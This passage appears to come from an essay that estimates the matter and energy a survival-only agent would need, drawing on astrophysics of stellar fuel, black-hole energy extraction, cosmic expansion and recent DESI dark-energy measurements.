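The agent would need far more matter if the number of partly correlated copies had to grow exponentially with the number of independent copies they replace. If 10^N partly correlated copies were only as safe as N independent ones, the agent in the worked example would need 10^14 copies after a trillion years and 10^39 after 10^37 years. If each copy weighed as much as a kilometre-sized rock, together they would outweigh fifty Earths after a trillion years and a supercluster by 10^37 years. Correlation this strong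 would give even a cautious agent a reason to gather matter on a cosmic scale, although spacing the copies out or building them differently might take far fewer resources.

Ecologists have studied a related problem in animal populations. According to Ovaskainen and Meerson (2010), in *Stochastic models of population extinction*, the average time to extinction grows exponentially with the size of the population when individuals die independently, but can grow only as a power of its size when good and bad conditions affect the whole population at once. An agent whose copies each have an independent 1 per cent risk needs six more copies to make its lifetime a trillion times longer. If its lifetime grew only as the square of the number of copies, it would need a million times as many.

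*Population extinction in a fluctuating environment* (2008) finds that strong, long-lasting disturbances make the average time to extinction independent of population size, so extra copies would not help. In the model in *A comprehensive phase diagram for logistic populations in fluctuating environment* (2019), the time to extinction grows exponentially with population size as long as the population can still grow in bad years. If it shrinks in bad years, a long enough run of them can wipe it out. This suggests that an agent should make sure it can replace copies faster than it loses them, even in its worst years. It has an advantage over animals because it can plan repairs and store materials in advance.

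Faults in the repair system are another common-mode risk. The system might overlook a lost copy, or it might replace one with a defective copy. Sandberg and Armstrong suggest running several independent repair systems, with a higher-level system to replace any that break, and adding levels very slowly. Using different designs also helps. The procedure in *Survival Strategies* puts each new backup on a different model of hard drive, so a manufacturing defect in one model would not ruin them all.

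Moving copies further apart is less useful against a change in the state of empty space, which would spread at close to the speed of light. Accelerating expansion would eventually put some galaxies beyond the reach of such a change, but copies there could no longer replace one another. If each isolated region had the same constant risk, the last survivor of a million regions would last on average only about 14 times as long as a single region. Spreading across a million galaxies would therefore prolong the agent's survival, but by very little relative to the effort.

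### How much matter the copies take

Physics limits how many copies an agent can make. Because nothing travels faster than light, the number can grow no faster than the cube of time, though this is far more than the worked example needs. Sandberg and Armstrong add that cosmic expansion eventually cuts off the supply of material, so the number must stop growing. This rules out surviving forever by adding copies, but the limit is very high. If each copy weighs as much as the kilometre-sized rock, the mass of the Earth is enough for 1.7 trillion copies. At a risk of 1 per cent each, independent accidents would take a number of years with more than three trillion digits to destroy them all at once. Sandberg and Armstrong see a more serious problem in the possibility that matter itself may become too unstable to store information.

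Independent accidents therefore give an agent that wants only to survive a reason to occupy several well-separated places, but no reason to collect galaxies. Each running copy needs its own fuel, however. Fourteen copies using 10^12 watts each would consume an Earth mass in about 1.2 × 10^21 years, compared with 1.7 × 10^22 years for a single copy. The agent can avoid most of this extra fuel use by running one copy and keeping the others as inert records.

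## Burning stars as wasted fuel

Even a single running copy of the agent needs fuel, and the Sun is burning its own far faster than the agent could use it. The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, so one second of its output could run a 10^12-watt agent for about 12 million years. A perfectly efficient square collector 27 kilometres on each side, at the Earth's distance from the Sun, could supply that agent. Almost all the other sunlight escapes into space. Stellar waste is the usable energy that stars radiate without anyone using it, and it looks like a huge loss to an agent that will one day need fuel.

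How much the agent should mind this waste depends on how much energy it can extract from matter. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2024) distinguishes two limits on a civilization that lives off one star. If the civilization only collects starlight, it cannot use energy faster than the star emits it. If it can convert the star's mass into energy, it can exceed that rate, but its total use can never exceed the star's mass times c².

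### How much of a star its light uses up

For an agent that can convert mass, Sandberg and colleagues find that shining costs a star very little. They assume that the Sun shines at its present brightness for 10^10 years, or 3.16 × 10^17 seconds, and that other stars emit energy in proportion to their mass. The calculation is short:

1. Multiplying the Sun's power by its lifetime gives about 1.2 × 10^44 joules.
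2. Dividing by c² gives the mass that the light carries away, 1.35 × 10^27 kilograms.
3. Dividing by the Sun's mass, 1.99 × 10^30 kilograms, gives 6.8 × 10^−4, or about 0.07 per cent.

That light could run the agent for 4 × 10^24 years, but the matter left behind could run it for 6 × 10^27. Gathering one extra star for every 1,500 would make up for the lost light. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that a civilization saving matter for later need not put out or enclose stars, activity that astronomers would probably have noticed. Their reasoning treats mass-energy as the scarce resource, though some physicists hold that negentropy is.

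In *Our Next Billion Years*, the physicist Tegmark gives nearly the same figure, 0.08 per cent, for a perfect Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors that surrounds a star and captures all its light. The figure is low because fusion converts only 0.7 per cent of hydrogen's mass into energy, and the Sun will have consumed only about a tenth of its hydrogen when it starts to swell into a red giant.

Both estimates are too low for the smallest stars, which burn all their hydrogen. Hydrogen makes up about 70 per cent of these stars, so they lose about 0.5 per cent of their mass. The Sun will also burn more hydrogen as a red giant, after the assumed 10^10 years. But fusion cannot release more than about 1 per cent of a star's mass, so an agent that could convert mass entirely into energy would still have at least about 99 per cent left to use.

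An agent that can only fuse hydrogen loses a much larger share of its usable energy when stars burn. Fusing all the Sun's hydrogen would yield about 9 × 10^44 joules, enough for 3 × 10^25 years at 10^12 watts. The Sun radiates about 14 per cent of that in its first 10^10 years, and more as a red giant. The smallest stars fuse all their hydrogen, so if nobody collects their light, a fusion-only agent loses all the energy it could have got from them.

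### Turning mass into energy

The agent's technology therefore matters more than the stars' brightness. The best-supported way to beat fusion is to let matter fall towards a black hole, because astronomers can already see this happening. The gas spirals inwards in a disc, speeds up, collides with itself and glows. Gas can orbit closer to a faster-spinning hole, so it gives off more energy before it plunges in. According to *Astrophysical Black Holes* (2019), the disc radiates 5.7 per cent of the infalling mass if the hole does not spin and 42 per cent at the theoretical maximum, with 20 to 30 per cent more realistic for a fast-spinning hole. *Black Holes at Work* (2009) puts the highest plausible figure at 32 per cent. Chemical reactions release about 10^−10 of the fuel's mass.

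These efficiencies apply to bright discs, but an agent that wants only to survive would prefer a dim one. *A Dyson Sphere around a black hole* (2021) calculates that a disc around a black hole with the mass of a star could give off hundreds of times as much light as an ordinary star. At 30 per cent efficiency, the agent would need only a little over a tonne of matter a year. But *Fundamental Concepts* (2018) notes that when gas arrives slowly and with little sideways motion, it can fall straight in and radiate very little. The agent might have to feed the hole in short bursts and store the output, and a disc as bright as a hundred Suns would release enough energy every second to maintain the agent for more than a billion years.

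A black hole's spin also stores energy, which the agent could extract through the Penrose process. *Rotating black holes* (Pinochet, 2025) explains this process for students. The agent throws an object into the ergosphere, a region just outside the hole where the hole's rotation drags everything around with it, and the object splits there. One piece falls into the hole along a path on which its total energy is negative, and the other flies out with more energy than the whole object originally had. The hole loses the difference and spins a little more slowly.

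The agent can recover only a limited amount of energy this way, because the area of a hole's horizon cannot shrink in classical physics. A hole of mass M spinning as fast as possible has a horizon area of 8πG²M²/c⁴, where G is the gravitational constant and c is the speed of light. A hole of the same mass that does not spin has twice that area. Once the spin is gone, the remaining mass must therefore be at least M/√2, so the agent can extract at most 29 per cent of the hole's original mass-energy. The yield falls steeply at lower spins. Pinochet's formula gives 3.4 per cent for a hole spinning at half the maximum, and he reports that most estimates for real holes are a little under 5 per cent.

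*Extracting Energy from Accretion into Kerr Black Hole* combines the two methods. Infalling gas spins the hole up, the hole passes its spin energy back to the disc, and the cycle starts again. In principle, this radiates about 43 per cent of the mass, but according to the paper, it is doubtful that the process could complete even one cycle.

To recover almost all the mass, the agent would have to use Hawking radiation. A black hole of five solar masses emits only about 10^−30 watts, but the power rises as the hole shrinks. Crane and Westmoreland (2009), in *Are Black Hole Starships Possible*, look for a hole small enough to be useful and large enough to last. For a starship, they settle on a hole of about a million tonnes, which would evaporate in decades to centuries unless matter was added. Their formulas give a mass of about 140 million tonnes for a hole that radiates 10^12 watts, which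 would last roughly 100 million years if left alone. To keep it at a constant size, the agent would have to add about 350 kilograms of matter a year.

Making the black hole would be very hard. Crane and Westmoreland propose using a laser to fire gamma rays inwards from all sides until the rays are dense enough to collapse. For their million-tonne hole, the laser would contain a billion tonnes of active material. They place the project "at the edge of possibility" and warn that unknown effects of quantum gravity could make it easier or harder. Some of the hole's output would also be difficult to use because it consists of neutrinos and particles with mass.

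Feeding the hole may be harder still. The agent's hole would be about a quarter as wide as a proton, and matter would have to enter it against a strong outward flow of radiation. *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2014) includes this kind of conversion in its model, but acknowledges that nobody has worked out the thermodynamics of feeding such a hole and calls its estimates for the depth and speed of conversion "effectively pure guesses". An earlier paper, *Possible Implications of the Quantum Theory of Gravity*, suggests that black holes could keep a civilization from ever running out of free energy, because they can in principle convert matter forever and with perfect efficiency. This would work only while the civilization had matter to put in.

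Other proposals are no closer to working. *Using black holes as rechargeable batteries and nuclear reactors* (Mai and Yang, 2022) describes a way to recover at most 25 per cent of the input mass as electricity, but it would suit tiny black holes left over from the early universe, which nobody has detected. Tegmark imagines a "sphaelerizer", an engine that compresses matter to a few quadrillion degrees, at which quarks turn into lighter particles and almost all the mass becomes energy. He does not explain how to contain anything that hot. Antimatter releases all its mass as energy when it meets ordinary matter, but the agent would have to make it first, so it only stores energy. Crane and Westmoreland put the efficiency of present methods of making it below one part in ten million. Storing antimatter would also be a poor choice for an agent that wants to survive, because a leak could destroy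 everything nearby.

The third column of the table is the energy the Sun emits as light in 10^10 years, divided by the energy each method could extract from the whole Sun.

| Method | Share of mass released | Share of usable energy lost as sunlight | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fusing all the hydrogen | 0.5% | 14% | Happens in small stars |
| Disc around a hole that does not spin | 5.7% | 1% | Seen in nature, never engineered |
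| Disc around a fast-spinning hole | 20–30% | 0.2–0.3% | Seen in nature, never engineered |
| Mai and Yang's battery | 25% | 0.3% | Theoretical |
| Hawking radiation | Close to 100% | 0.07% | Theoretical, and nobody has observed the radiation |

An agent that expects to master even the least efficient of the black-hole methods can let the stars burn and lose about 1 per cent. If it is unsure whether it will ever master any of them, it has some reason to save hydrogen as insurance.

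### Saving light and saving hydrogen

A Dyson sphere would capture a star's energy but not store it. An agent that uses 10^12 watts would consume only a few parts in 10^15 of what it collected and would have to store the rest. It could, in principle, turn the light into black holes. Crane and Westmoreland calculate that a solar panel a few hundred kilometres across, a million kilometres from the Sun, could gather enough energy in a year to make a black hole of a million tonnes. But a hole that small would radiate its energy away within centuries, and one heavy enough to last for trillions of years would release its energy far more slowly.

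Another approach is to make the star burn for longer. In *Lazarus Stars*, Scoggins and Kipping (2022) model star lifting, the removal of gas from a star to slow its fusion, as a way to keep a planet habitable while its star ages and brightens. They use computed life histories for stars of different masses to work out how much gas a civilization would have to remove each year to hold the light on the planet constant.

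They consider two versions. If the civilization keeps the gas inside the planet's orbit, the orbit does not change, so the star's brightness must stay constant. If it expels the gas from the system, the star's gravity weakens and the planet drifts outwards, so the star can brighten slightly. For the Sun, starting today, both versions require removing about 2 × 10^19 kilograms a year, or 2 per cent of the mass of the dwarf planet Ceres. Keeping the gas nearby extends the Sun's normal life from 10 billion years to 20 billion, and expelling it extends it to 16 billion.

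Lighter stars gain more. A star below about 0.6 solar masses that loses enough gas starts to mix its contents throughout, so it can burn hydrogen it otherwise could not. Most stars below about 0.3 solar masses can shrink gradually to a tenth of a solar mass and last for trillions of years.

The energy required looks small. Scoggins and Kipping estimate that lifting the gas and keeping it nearby would take 0.03 per cent of the Sun's output, and that driving it away in a stronger stellar wind would take about 3 per cent. They don't address the engineering or model the helium that has already built up in the core, which could make a star that has had gas removed behave differently from one that formed at the lower mass.

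They then consider a more ambitious plan, in which a civilization could lift gas ten times as fast, using at most a third of the Sun's output, until the Sun became a red dwarf. It could store the gas and feed it back gradually while removing the heavier elements. Such a star might last about 50 trillion years, though they admit that capturing the energy and storing the gas in a stable orbit would take "a leap of the imagination".

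An agent that wants only to survive has little use for a star that lasts this long, because even the dimmest red dwarf gives off billions of times more energy than the agent needs. Adams and Laughlin suggest that gas richer in heavy elements might one day form stars more than a thousand times fainter than today's dimmest, with surfaces near the freezing point of water. Even one of these could emit tens of millions of times the energy the agent needs.

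The agent would do better to keep the hydrogen and fuse it in its own reactor. To produce 10^12 watts, it would need about 50 tonnes of hydrogen a year. At that rate, the gas lifted from the Sun in one year of Scoggins and Kipping's basic plan would last almost 300 trillion years, several times as long as the star in their most ambitious plan. The reactor is the uncertain part, since only stars fuse ordinary hydrogen on a large scale and experimental reactors use rarer, heavier forms of it.

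It may not need to take fuel from the Sun. Jupiter is mostly hydrogen and too light to fuse it, so the planet is a store of unburnt fuel. Jupiter could supply the reactor for about 3 × 10^22 years, by which time the galaxy would long since have lost most of its stars.

An agent that wanted the Sun's hydrogen as well would have to divide it into at least 13 separate bodies, because Adams and Laughlin put the lightest body that can burn hydrogen at about 0.08 solar masses. The agent would also have to keep these bodies apart, since collisions between them can create new stars. At Scoggins and Kipping's two rates, taking the whole Sun apart would use about 30 million or 3 billion years of sunlight. The method that uses less energy would be well worth it for an agent that depended on fusion. For an agent with perfect conversion, the other method would use almost a third of the light it was meant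 to save.

Burning also isn't a complete waste, since it turns hydrogen into heavier elements. Sandberg and colleagues point out that these may be more useful for building computers. They expect ordinary matter to approach 20 per cent hydrogen, 60 per cent helium and 20 per cent everything else over about a trillion years. A survival-only agent needs some of the heavier elements for its body, spare parts and copies.

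### Matter lost in other ways

Galaxies lose more matter through other processes than through starlight. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that about 2.5 per cent of the mass that goes into stars ends up in black holes when heavy stars collapse, almost 40 times the fraction that a Sun-like star radiates away. The agent can't build anything from matter in a black hole, though it may recover part of the energy by the methods above.

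Preventing stars heavier than about 25 solar masses from forming could reduce this loss. Sandberg and colleagues suggest adding dust to gas clouds so that they cool faster and break into smaller pieces. In a galaxy that forms one solar mass of stars a year, this would take about a hundred-thousandth of a solar mass of dust a year, and dying stars produce more than a hundred times that amount of heavy elements. The method would do nothing about existing black holes.

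Exploding stars and active galactic centres also blow gas out of galaxies. Estimates of the outflow in these galactic winds range from 0.01 to 10 times the star-formation rate. A burst of star formation can remove up to a million solar masses of gas from a dwarf galaxy, and up to ten billion from the brightest infrared galaxies. Large galaxies probably keep most of their gas, because the gravity and drag of their dark-matter halos hold it back. Sandberg and colleagues cite an estimate that less than 4 per cent escapes, and gas falling in from outside may more than replace it.

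They even consider wrapping the galaxy in a graphene balloon. It would weigh 1.8 million solar masses and save only about ten times its weight in gas. Collecting the carbon would require processing some 400 million solar masses of stars or gas clouds, so they judge the scheme unlikely to be worthwhile.

Sandberg and colleagues also assume that the stars a galaxy eventually ejects become too thinly spread to be useful. This is a serious loss for a civilization that wants the whole galaxy, but a much smaller one for an agent that lives beside one star. An agent ejected along with its star keeps its fuel. It loses its more distant copies and any chance of collecting more stars, but it has about 10^19 years before that happens to decide whether to collect them.

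### Astronomical waste

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) is the best-known argument that unused stars are a loss, which it measures in human lives. Bostrom assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the region of galaxies around our own, contains 10^13 stars. A computer powered by one star could perform about 10^42 operations a second, and simulating a human brain takes about 10^17. The supercluster could therefore support 10^38 simulated people at once. If each life lasts about a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster loses 10^38 lives, or roughly 10^29 a second. If the settlers are instead biological humans, at ten billion per star, the loss is still more than ten trillion lives a second.

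Bostrom argues that, for someone who wants as many good lives as possible, making sure that humanity settles space at all is much more important than settling it soon. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas people today can speed up or delay settlement by only years or decades. He calculates that reducing the risk of extinction or permanent stagnation by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

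His figures measure lost lives, 10^38 for each century of delay, rather than lost survival time. A survival-only agent attaches no value to those lives. If it spends the century beside one star, it has survived the century, whatever happens to the other stars. It loses only fuel that it might have wanted later. If mass could be converted perfectly into energy, a century of shining would use up about seven trillionths of a Sun-like star's mass.

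Bostrom's argument applies to any view that adds up value across people and does not discount the future. Part of it also applies to an agent that maximizes its expected lifetime, because that agent adds up its own years in the same way. Such an agent has a reason to save fuel, but an agent that wants to reach a date it can already reach on Jupiter's hydrogen has no such reason.

His preference for safety over speed applies even more strongly. Suppose the agent's lifetime is proportional to the fuel it controls, starting with the whole Sun. A one-percentage-point risk of immediate destruction is then as bad as losing 1 per cent of the fuel. If the agent can only fuse hydrogen, the Sun takes about 700 million years to burn that much. If it can convert mass perfectly into energy, letting the Sun shine for 10^10 years is no worse than a risk of 0.07 percentage points. A star-lifting project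 with a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing the agent would not be worth starting just to save that light.

Bostrom also discusses the view, closer to a survival goal, that what matters is how well life goes for people who exist now or will exist anyway. He argues that there is at least a 1 per cent chance that some people alive today will live to use cosmic resources, perhaps to prolong their experienced lives indefinitely. They would have to balance speed against safety, because they could die of old age before the technology arrived. A survival-only agent with an ageing body would have the same reason to hurry to get the technology that keeps it alive, but no such reason to hurry to collect starlight.

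According to EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, later authors mostly use Bostrom's phrase for the loss from never expanding, or from expanding badly, rather than the loss from delay. The difference also matters to an agent that wants only to survive. If it delays collecting a star that stays within reach, it loses a small fraction of the star's mass, but it can lose the whole star if the expansion of space is carrying the star's galaxy away.

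## How cosmic expansion limits what can be gathered

Once the expansion of space has carried a galaxy far enough away, nothing can ever bring it back, but a galaxy that gravity holds nearby will still be there in a trillion years. Expansion therefore limits the time the agent has to gather distant matter, but it doesn't limit how long the agent can wait before using what it has gathered.

Cosmologists track the expansion of space with the scale factor, a, which equals 1 today. Dividing the distance to a galaxy by a gives its comoving distance, which stays roughly fixed while space expands. In a short time dt, light crosses a comoving distance of c dt/a. Astronomers find that the expansion is speeding up, and they call the unknown cause dark energy. If dark energy keeps a constant density, a will eventually double about every 12 billion years. Light will then cover half as much comoving distance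 in each 12-billion-year period as in the one before, so the total comoving distance it can cover is finite. If a grew at a steady rate instead, that total would have no limit, and light could eventually reach any galaxy.

Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that a signal leaving Earth today could reach galaxies that are now up to 16.5 billion light years away. He calls this region the affectable universe. It contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5 per cent of those we can observe. Some of them recede faster than light, but a signal can still reach them because the space behind it also expands, adding to its distance from Earth. Ord's far-future limit of 17.3 billion light years is close to Krauss and Starkman's horizon of about 18 billion.

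An agent could not see a galaxy cross this boundary. Light that left the galaxy earlier keeps arriving, ever redder and fainter, and the galaxy's image seems to slow down as it nears the moment of crossing. The agent could therefore still see galaxies that it no longer has time to reach. *The Long-Term Future of Extragalactic Astronomy* adds that the most distant galaxies cross first.

### How much is within reach, and for how long

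About three galaxies pass out of reach each year, which is one part in five billion of the affectable universe. At that rate, a delay of 50 million years loses 1 per cent. A delay of a billion years loses about 20 per cent, and ten billion about 80 per cent. Ord concludes there is little reason to rush, because a year's delay is worthwhile if it improves the chance of success by even one part in five billion.

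Spacecraft can't reach as far as light can. Sandberg and colleagues estimate what a civilization could reach at three launch speeds, using assumptions from *Eternity in six hours*, a 2013 paper by Armstrong and Sandberg. In that paper, a civilization uses the resources of one solar system to launch self-copying probes towards a large part of the visible universe.

| Launch speed (share of light speed) | Distance reached (billion light years) | Total mass (kg) | Mass in stars (kg) |
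|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.0 | 6.3 × 10^50 | 5.2 × 10^48 |
| 80% | 7.6 | 4.2 × 10^51 | 3.5 × 10^49 |
| 99% | 13.3 | 2.3 × 10^52 | 1.9 × 10^50 |

These are the distances a probe would cover if it coasted after launch. Expansion slows a coasting probe relative to the galaxies it passes, which can halve its range. A probe that refuelled at galaxies along the way to keep its speed up could reach 8.2 billion light years at half the speed of light.

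To extend its fuel supply, a survival-only agent has to bring matter together in one place or move to a place that already has more. Colonies in galaxies that drift apart cannot send fuel to one another, so each has to live on what it finds locally. A thousand isolated colonies with equal stores would all run out at about the same time. They would protect the agent against accidents, if it counts copies as itself, but they would not make its fuel last longer.

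Bringing matter home also halves the agent's range, because it must travel out and back before expansion makes the return trip impossible. Even at the speed of light, it could fetch matter only from galaxies that are now within 8.2 billion light years. Ord estimates that there are two billion of them.

### What gravity keeps together

How much the agent can keep without doing anything depends on which structures stay bound. Busha, Adams and colleagues (2003), in *Future Evolution of Cosmic Structure in an Accelerating Universe*, worked this out for a small body at distance r from a mass M. Gravity pulls the body inwards, and this pull weakens with distance. Dark energy pushes it outwards, and that push grows with distance. If the body is now moving with the general expansion, it will eventually stop and turn back only if

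M / (10^12 solar masses) > 3 × (r / 1 megaparsec)^3

The formula assumes that space now expands at 70 kilometres per second per megaparsec (3.26 million light years). For the Milky Way, the limit is about 0.7 megaparsecs. The Virgo cluster, the nearest large cluster of galaxies, is 16 megaparsecs away and has less than a hundredth of the mass needed to keep the Milky Way gravitationally bound to it.

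Busha and colleagues tested the formula by simulating a region of the universe until space had grown a hundredfold. Test particles that started out moving with the expansion followed the formula closely. The limit for ordinary matter in the simulation was about 10 per cent larger, because gravity had already slowed that matter.

Our galaxy is gravitationally bound only to the other galaxies in the Local Group, which has 55 members by Ord's count. Busha and colleagues put the group's mass at about 2.3 × 10^12 times the Sun's. Converted perfectly into energy, that mass would last the agent about 1.3 × 10^40 years at the 10^12 watts used in earlier examples. Stars make up just under 1 per cent of the mass in Sandberg and colleagues' inventory, so they alone would last the agent about 10^38 years.

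An agent that stayed put could not keep the supercluster listed in the earlier table of lifetimes, because cosmic expansion would pull it apart. Sandberg and colleagues' figure for its mass equals the average density of matter multiplied by the volume of a sphere 100 megaparsecs in radius. A sphere of that size would need about 18 times as much mass for gravity to hold it together.

Sandberg and colleagues expect the Local Group to be entirely separate from other groups in 100 billion years. Busha and colleagues calculate that typical clusters become isolated when the universe is about 120 billion years old. Smaller groups take longer, and they estimate that the Local Group will be isolated at a cosmic age of 175 billion years, or about 160 billion years from now. Ord's figure is about 150 billion years from now. The estimates are close because distances grow exponentially, so even a tenfold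 error in the starting distances would shift the date by only about 40 billion years. Slower spacecraft have less time, and at 2 per cent of the speed of light, the last departure from the Local Group is about 80 billion years away.

After that, the agent can use its store as slowly as it likes, because expansion has almost no effect inside a bound group. Stars that escape from the group can still drift beyond the horizon and be lost.

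### Hauling matter home

Sandberg and colleagues estimate how much matter a civilization could pull back against the expansion. They treat each piece of matter as a rocket that burns part of itself:

1. A galaxy at distance r recedes at a speed v of about H0 × r, where H0 is the present expansion rate. Matter from there must gain at least that much speed towards home.
2. The best possible rocket turns mass into light and fires it backwards. The fraction of its mass that remains is then √((1 − v/c)/(1 + v/c)), or about 90 per cent at a tenth of the speed of light and 58 per cent at half.
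3. Someone has to travel to the galaxy first. By the time they arrive, even at the speed of light, it is receding faster by a factor of e^(H0 r/c).
4. Adding up what survives from every distance gives the total haul.

The total is about 2,700 times the mass of the home supercluster, which is assumed to be 50 megaparsecs in radius and 20 times denser than average. Only 7.7 per cent of the reachable mass arrives, counting everything out to about 14.5 billion light years. But step 3 rules out hauling anything from beyond 8.2 billion light years, the same limit that Ord finds for a round trip. About 42 per cent of the matter within that limit would arrive.

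The calculation leaves out the fuel needed to slow down at home and the extra speed needed because the expansion is accelerating. It also assumes that the civilization can use all matter as fuel, including dark matter and thin gas. If it can't use dark matter or thin gas, Sandberg and colleagues expect the amount gathered to shrink about a hundredfold. But the usable matter at home would shrink by a similar factor, so the amount gathered would still be thousands of times what the agent could use at home. That comparison doesn't subtract the extra fuel for the journey or the energy needed to pull stars out of their clusters.

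Storing all the gathered matter would also be a problem. Its mass would be about 2 × 10^51 kilograms, and a black hole of that mass would have a radius of about 90 megaparsecs, so the matter would collapse if it were packed into the original supercluster. The agent would have to keep it spread over hundreds of millions of light years, or bring home only the small part it could use.

The agent could also convert matter into radiation on the spot, beam the radiation to a black hole at home, and later extract the energy from the black hole. Because momentum is conserved, only half of the radiation could go inwards, and expansion would weaken it on the way.

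A less demanding plan would use a star's own light to move it. *Life Versus Dark Energy* (Hooper, 2018) describes a civilization that spreads outwards, encloses each star it reaches and uses the captured energy to push the star towards its own home. If all the energy becomes kinetic energy of the star, the star reaches a speed of √(2Lt/M), where L is its power output, t is time and M is its mass. For a star like the Sun, that is 1.2 per cent of the speed of light after a billion years. Reflecting the light in one direction would produce less than a hundredth of that speed.

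Stars between about 0.2 and 1 solar masses suit this plan best. Heavier ones burn out before they arrive, and lighter ones produce too little energy to overcome the expansion. Hooper finds that if the stars travel at up to 10 per cent of the speed of light, the civilization could collect suitable ones from as far as about 50 megaparsecs away, and in the best case 65. At 1 per cent, the range is about 20 megaparsecs. Collecting stars at the higher speed would increase the starlight available in the Local Group 30 billion years from now by a factor of several thousand.

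These figures are optimistic. They assume that the civilization reaches every star at the start of the star's life, and Hooper leaves the civilization to work out how to propel them. The assumption of perfect efficiency is especially hard to meet. When a star pushes against propellant, the lighter of the two takes most of the energy, so the star gets nearly all of it only if the propellant is much heavier. If their masses are equal, the star gets half the energy and reaches about 70 per cent of the speed it would have at perfect efficiency. Sandberg and colleagues describe a method that relies more on gravity, in which mirrors nudge stars into close encounters that eventually fling them past a galaxy's central black hole at about 1,000 kilometres per second. That speed would cancel the present expansion only out to about 14 megaparsecs, not quite as far as the Virgo cluster.

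Starlight is also a poor measure of what the agent gains, because the gain depends on how the agent extracts energy. If it can convert mass into energy by the black-hole methods, using a star's light to save its mass is worthwhile. But an agent that can only fuse hydrogen would receive many Sun-like stars with much of their useful fuel already used up.

Moving the agent may be much easier than moving the stars. Ord notes that a civilization could travel to the largest existing clusters. In Busha and colleagues' simulation of a region about 1.2 billion light years across, the heaviest clump grows to about 3 × 10^15 solar masses. That is over a thousand times the mass of the Local Group, and gravity would hold it together without any effort from the agent. The journey would still be dangerous, since the spacecraft would have to survive for millions of years between galaxies and then slow down.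 An agent that counts copies as itself could send one and also stay at home.

### Whether dark energy is fading

All these limits assume that dark energy has a constant density. This corresponds to w = −1, where w is dark energy's pressure divided by its energy density. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), on a telescope in Arizona, tests whether the density is constant by mapping galaxies. Ripples in the early universe left galaxies with a slight tendency to be about 500 million light years apart, as measured today. The apparent size of this separation at different distances shows how fast space was expanding at different times.

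In March 2025, the DESI collaboration published results from nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars, which it fitted with w = w0 + wa(1 − a), where w0 is today's value and wa describes the change. According to the Czech news report *47 milionů galaxií na jedné mapě* (volny.centrum.cz), DESI's data alone differ from a constant by only 2.3 sigma. Combining them with the cosmic background radiation and supernova catalogues gives stronger results. *Breaking Free from the Swampland of Impossible Universes through the DESI Portal* (2026) lists the significance of each combination before and after recalibration of the supernova data.

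| Data combined with DESI | 2024 release | 2025 release | After supernova recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background radiation | 2.6σ | 3.1σ | 3.1σ |
| Background radiation and Pantheon+ supernovae | 2.5σ | 2.8σ | 3.2σ |
| Background radiation and Union3 supernovae | 3.5σ | 3.8σ | 3.3σ |
| Background radiation and Dark Energy Survey supernovae | 3.9σ | 4.2σ | 3.3σ |

If dark energy were constant and the data had no hidden errors, chance would produce a 4.2-sigma difference about once in 37,000 tries and a 3.3-sigma difference about once in a thousand. Physicists usually require 5 sigma before claiming a discovery. The four rows also share data, so they are not separate confirmations. *Beyond j=1* (2026) similarly warns against counting overlapping results as independent evidence.

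The main worry is that the datasets don't fit together. *The Status of Single Scalar Field Dark Energy* (2026) reports a disagreement of 2 to 3.7 sigma between DESI and the background radiation if dark energy is constant. Letting dark energy change over time eases the conflict, but correcting an undetected error in either dataset might too. The same review cites an analysis that finds no evidence for change. *Dark Energy in the DESI Era* (2026) finds that the evidence for change is considerably weaker with some supernova catalogues. mosregtoday.ru's *Иллюзия новой физики* describes an analysis by Afroz and Mukherjee, who compared DESI with the Pantheon+ supernovae and found that their distances disagree by an amount that varies with cosmic time. Once they allowed for this, the data were again compatible with constant dark energy.

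Opinion remains divided on whether dark energy is constant. Space Daily's *In March 2025, DESI used nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars* (2026) reports that a 2026 result moved part of the evidence back towards a constant. Catherine Heymans, an astrophysicist interviewed in Schilling's *Dark energy could be fading* (2026), is "very convinced" that the universe may be expanding differently than expected. DESI has now mapped more than 47 million galaxies and quasars, and the full five-year analysis is expected in 2027, according to volny.centrum.cz.

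Even a confirmed change would not tell the agent how much time it has. The formula for w is a fit to the past, and with a negative wa it makes w grow without limit as space expands, which nobody should take as a forecast. The effect on the deadline depends on where w settles:

- **Between −1 and −1/3.** Expansion would keep accelerating, but more gently, and the agent could still reach only a finite number of galaxies. By Busha and colleagues' formula, a constant w of −0.9 would let light travel about 22 per cent further than under a constant dark energy density, and −0.5 about four times as far. Their formulas also imply that at −0.9 the Local Group would take at least twice as long to become isolated.
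- **Between −1/3 and 0.** Expansion would no longer accelerate, and no galaxy would be permanently out of reach. Ord doubts that this would provide unlimited fuel, because most matter may decay before the agent arrives and other civilizations may already have claimed the rest.
- **Below −1.** If w stayed there, expansion would eventually tear apart every bound structure, including the agent's store. The agent would then have a deadline for using its matter as well as for gathering it.

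Schilling also mentions a remote possibility that expansion reverses and the universe collapses. More fuel would be little help in surviving that. According to *Dark Energy and Life's Ultimate Future*, the physicist Tipler argued that a civilization could steer the collapse so that it experienced infinite time within a finite period. But his plan requires the civilization to colonize the entire universe first.

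An agent that waits for better measurements loses very little. If dark energy turns out to be constant, cosmic expansion will have carried about 3,000 of the 20 billion galaxies reachable today out of reach during a thousand years of further research.

### Which survival goals face the deadline

If an agent used 10^12 watts and converted matter to energy perfectly, the Local Group's stars alone could power it for longer than protons would last, assuming a proton lifetime of 10^37 years. An agent that wants to survive only until an earlier date, or that cannot outlive its protons, therefore has no need to gather resources from beyond the group unless it uses far more power or converts matter far less efficiently.

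The limit set by cosmic expansion matters most to an agent that maximizes its expected lifetime and has already made itself extremely safe. For such an agent, each distant galaxy it brings within a bound structure adds years in proportion to the galaxy's usable mass. Even this agent has time to prepare, since waiting a million years reduces the resources it could reach by only about one part in 5,000. The wait would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of a fatal mistake by more than 0.02 percentage points.

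Under the other versions of the goal, the agent has little reason to hurry, since it might not need fuel from outside the group for 10^38 years. The exception is an agent that wants never to end, if a larger store would make endless survival more likely under some possible physics.

Isolation also benefits any agent that fears its neighbours. Sandberg and colleagues note that a civilization wanting guaranteed separation from competitors would value the growing gaps between galaxy groups. After about 150 billion years, nobody outside the Local Group could reach an agent that had stayed there, so it would need to defend itself only against others already inside.

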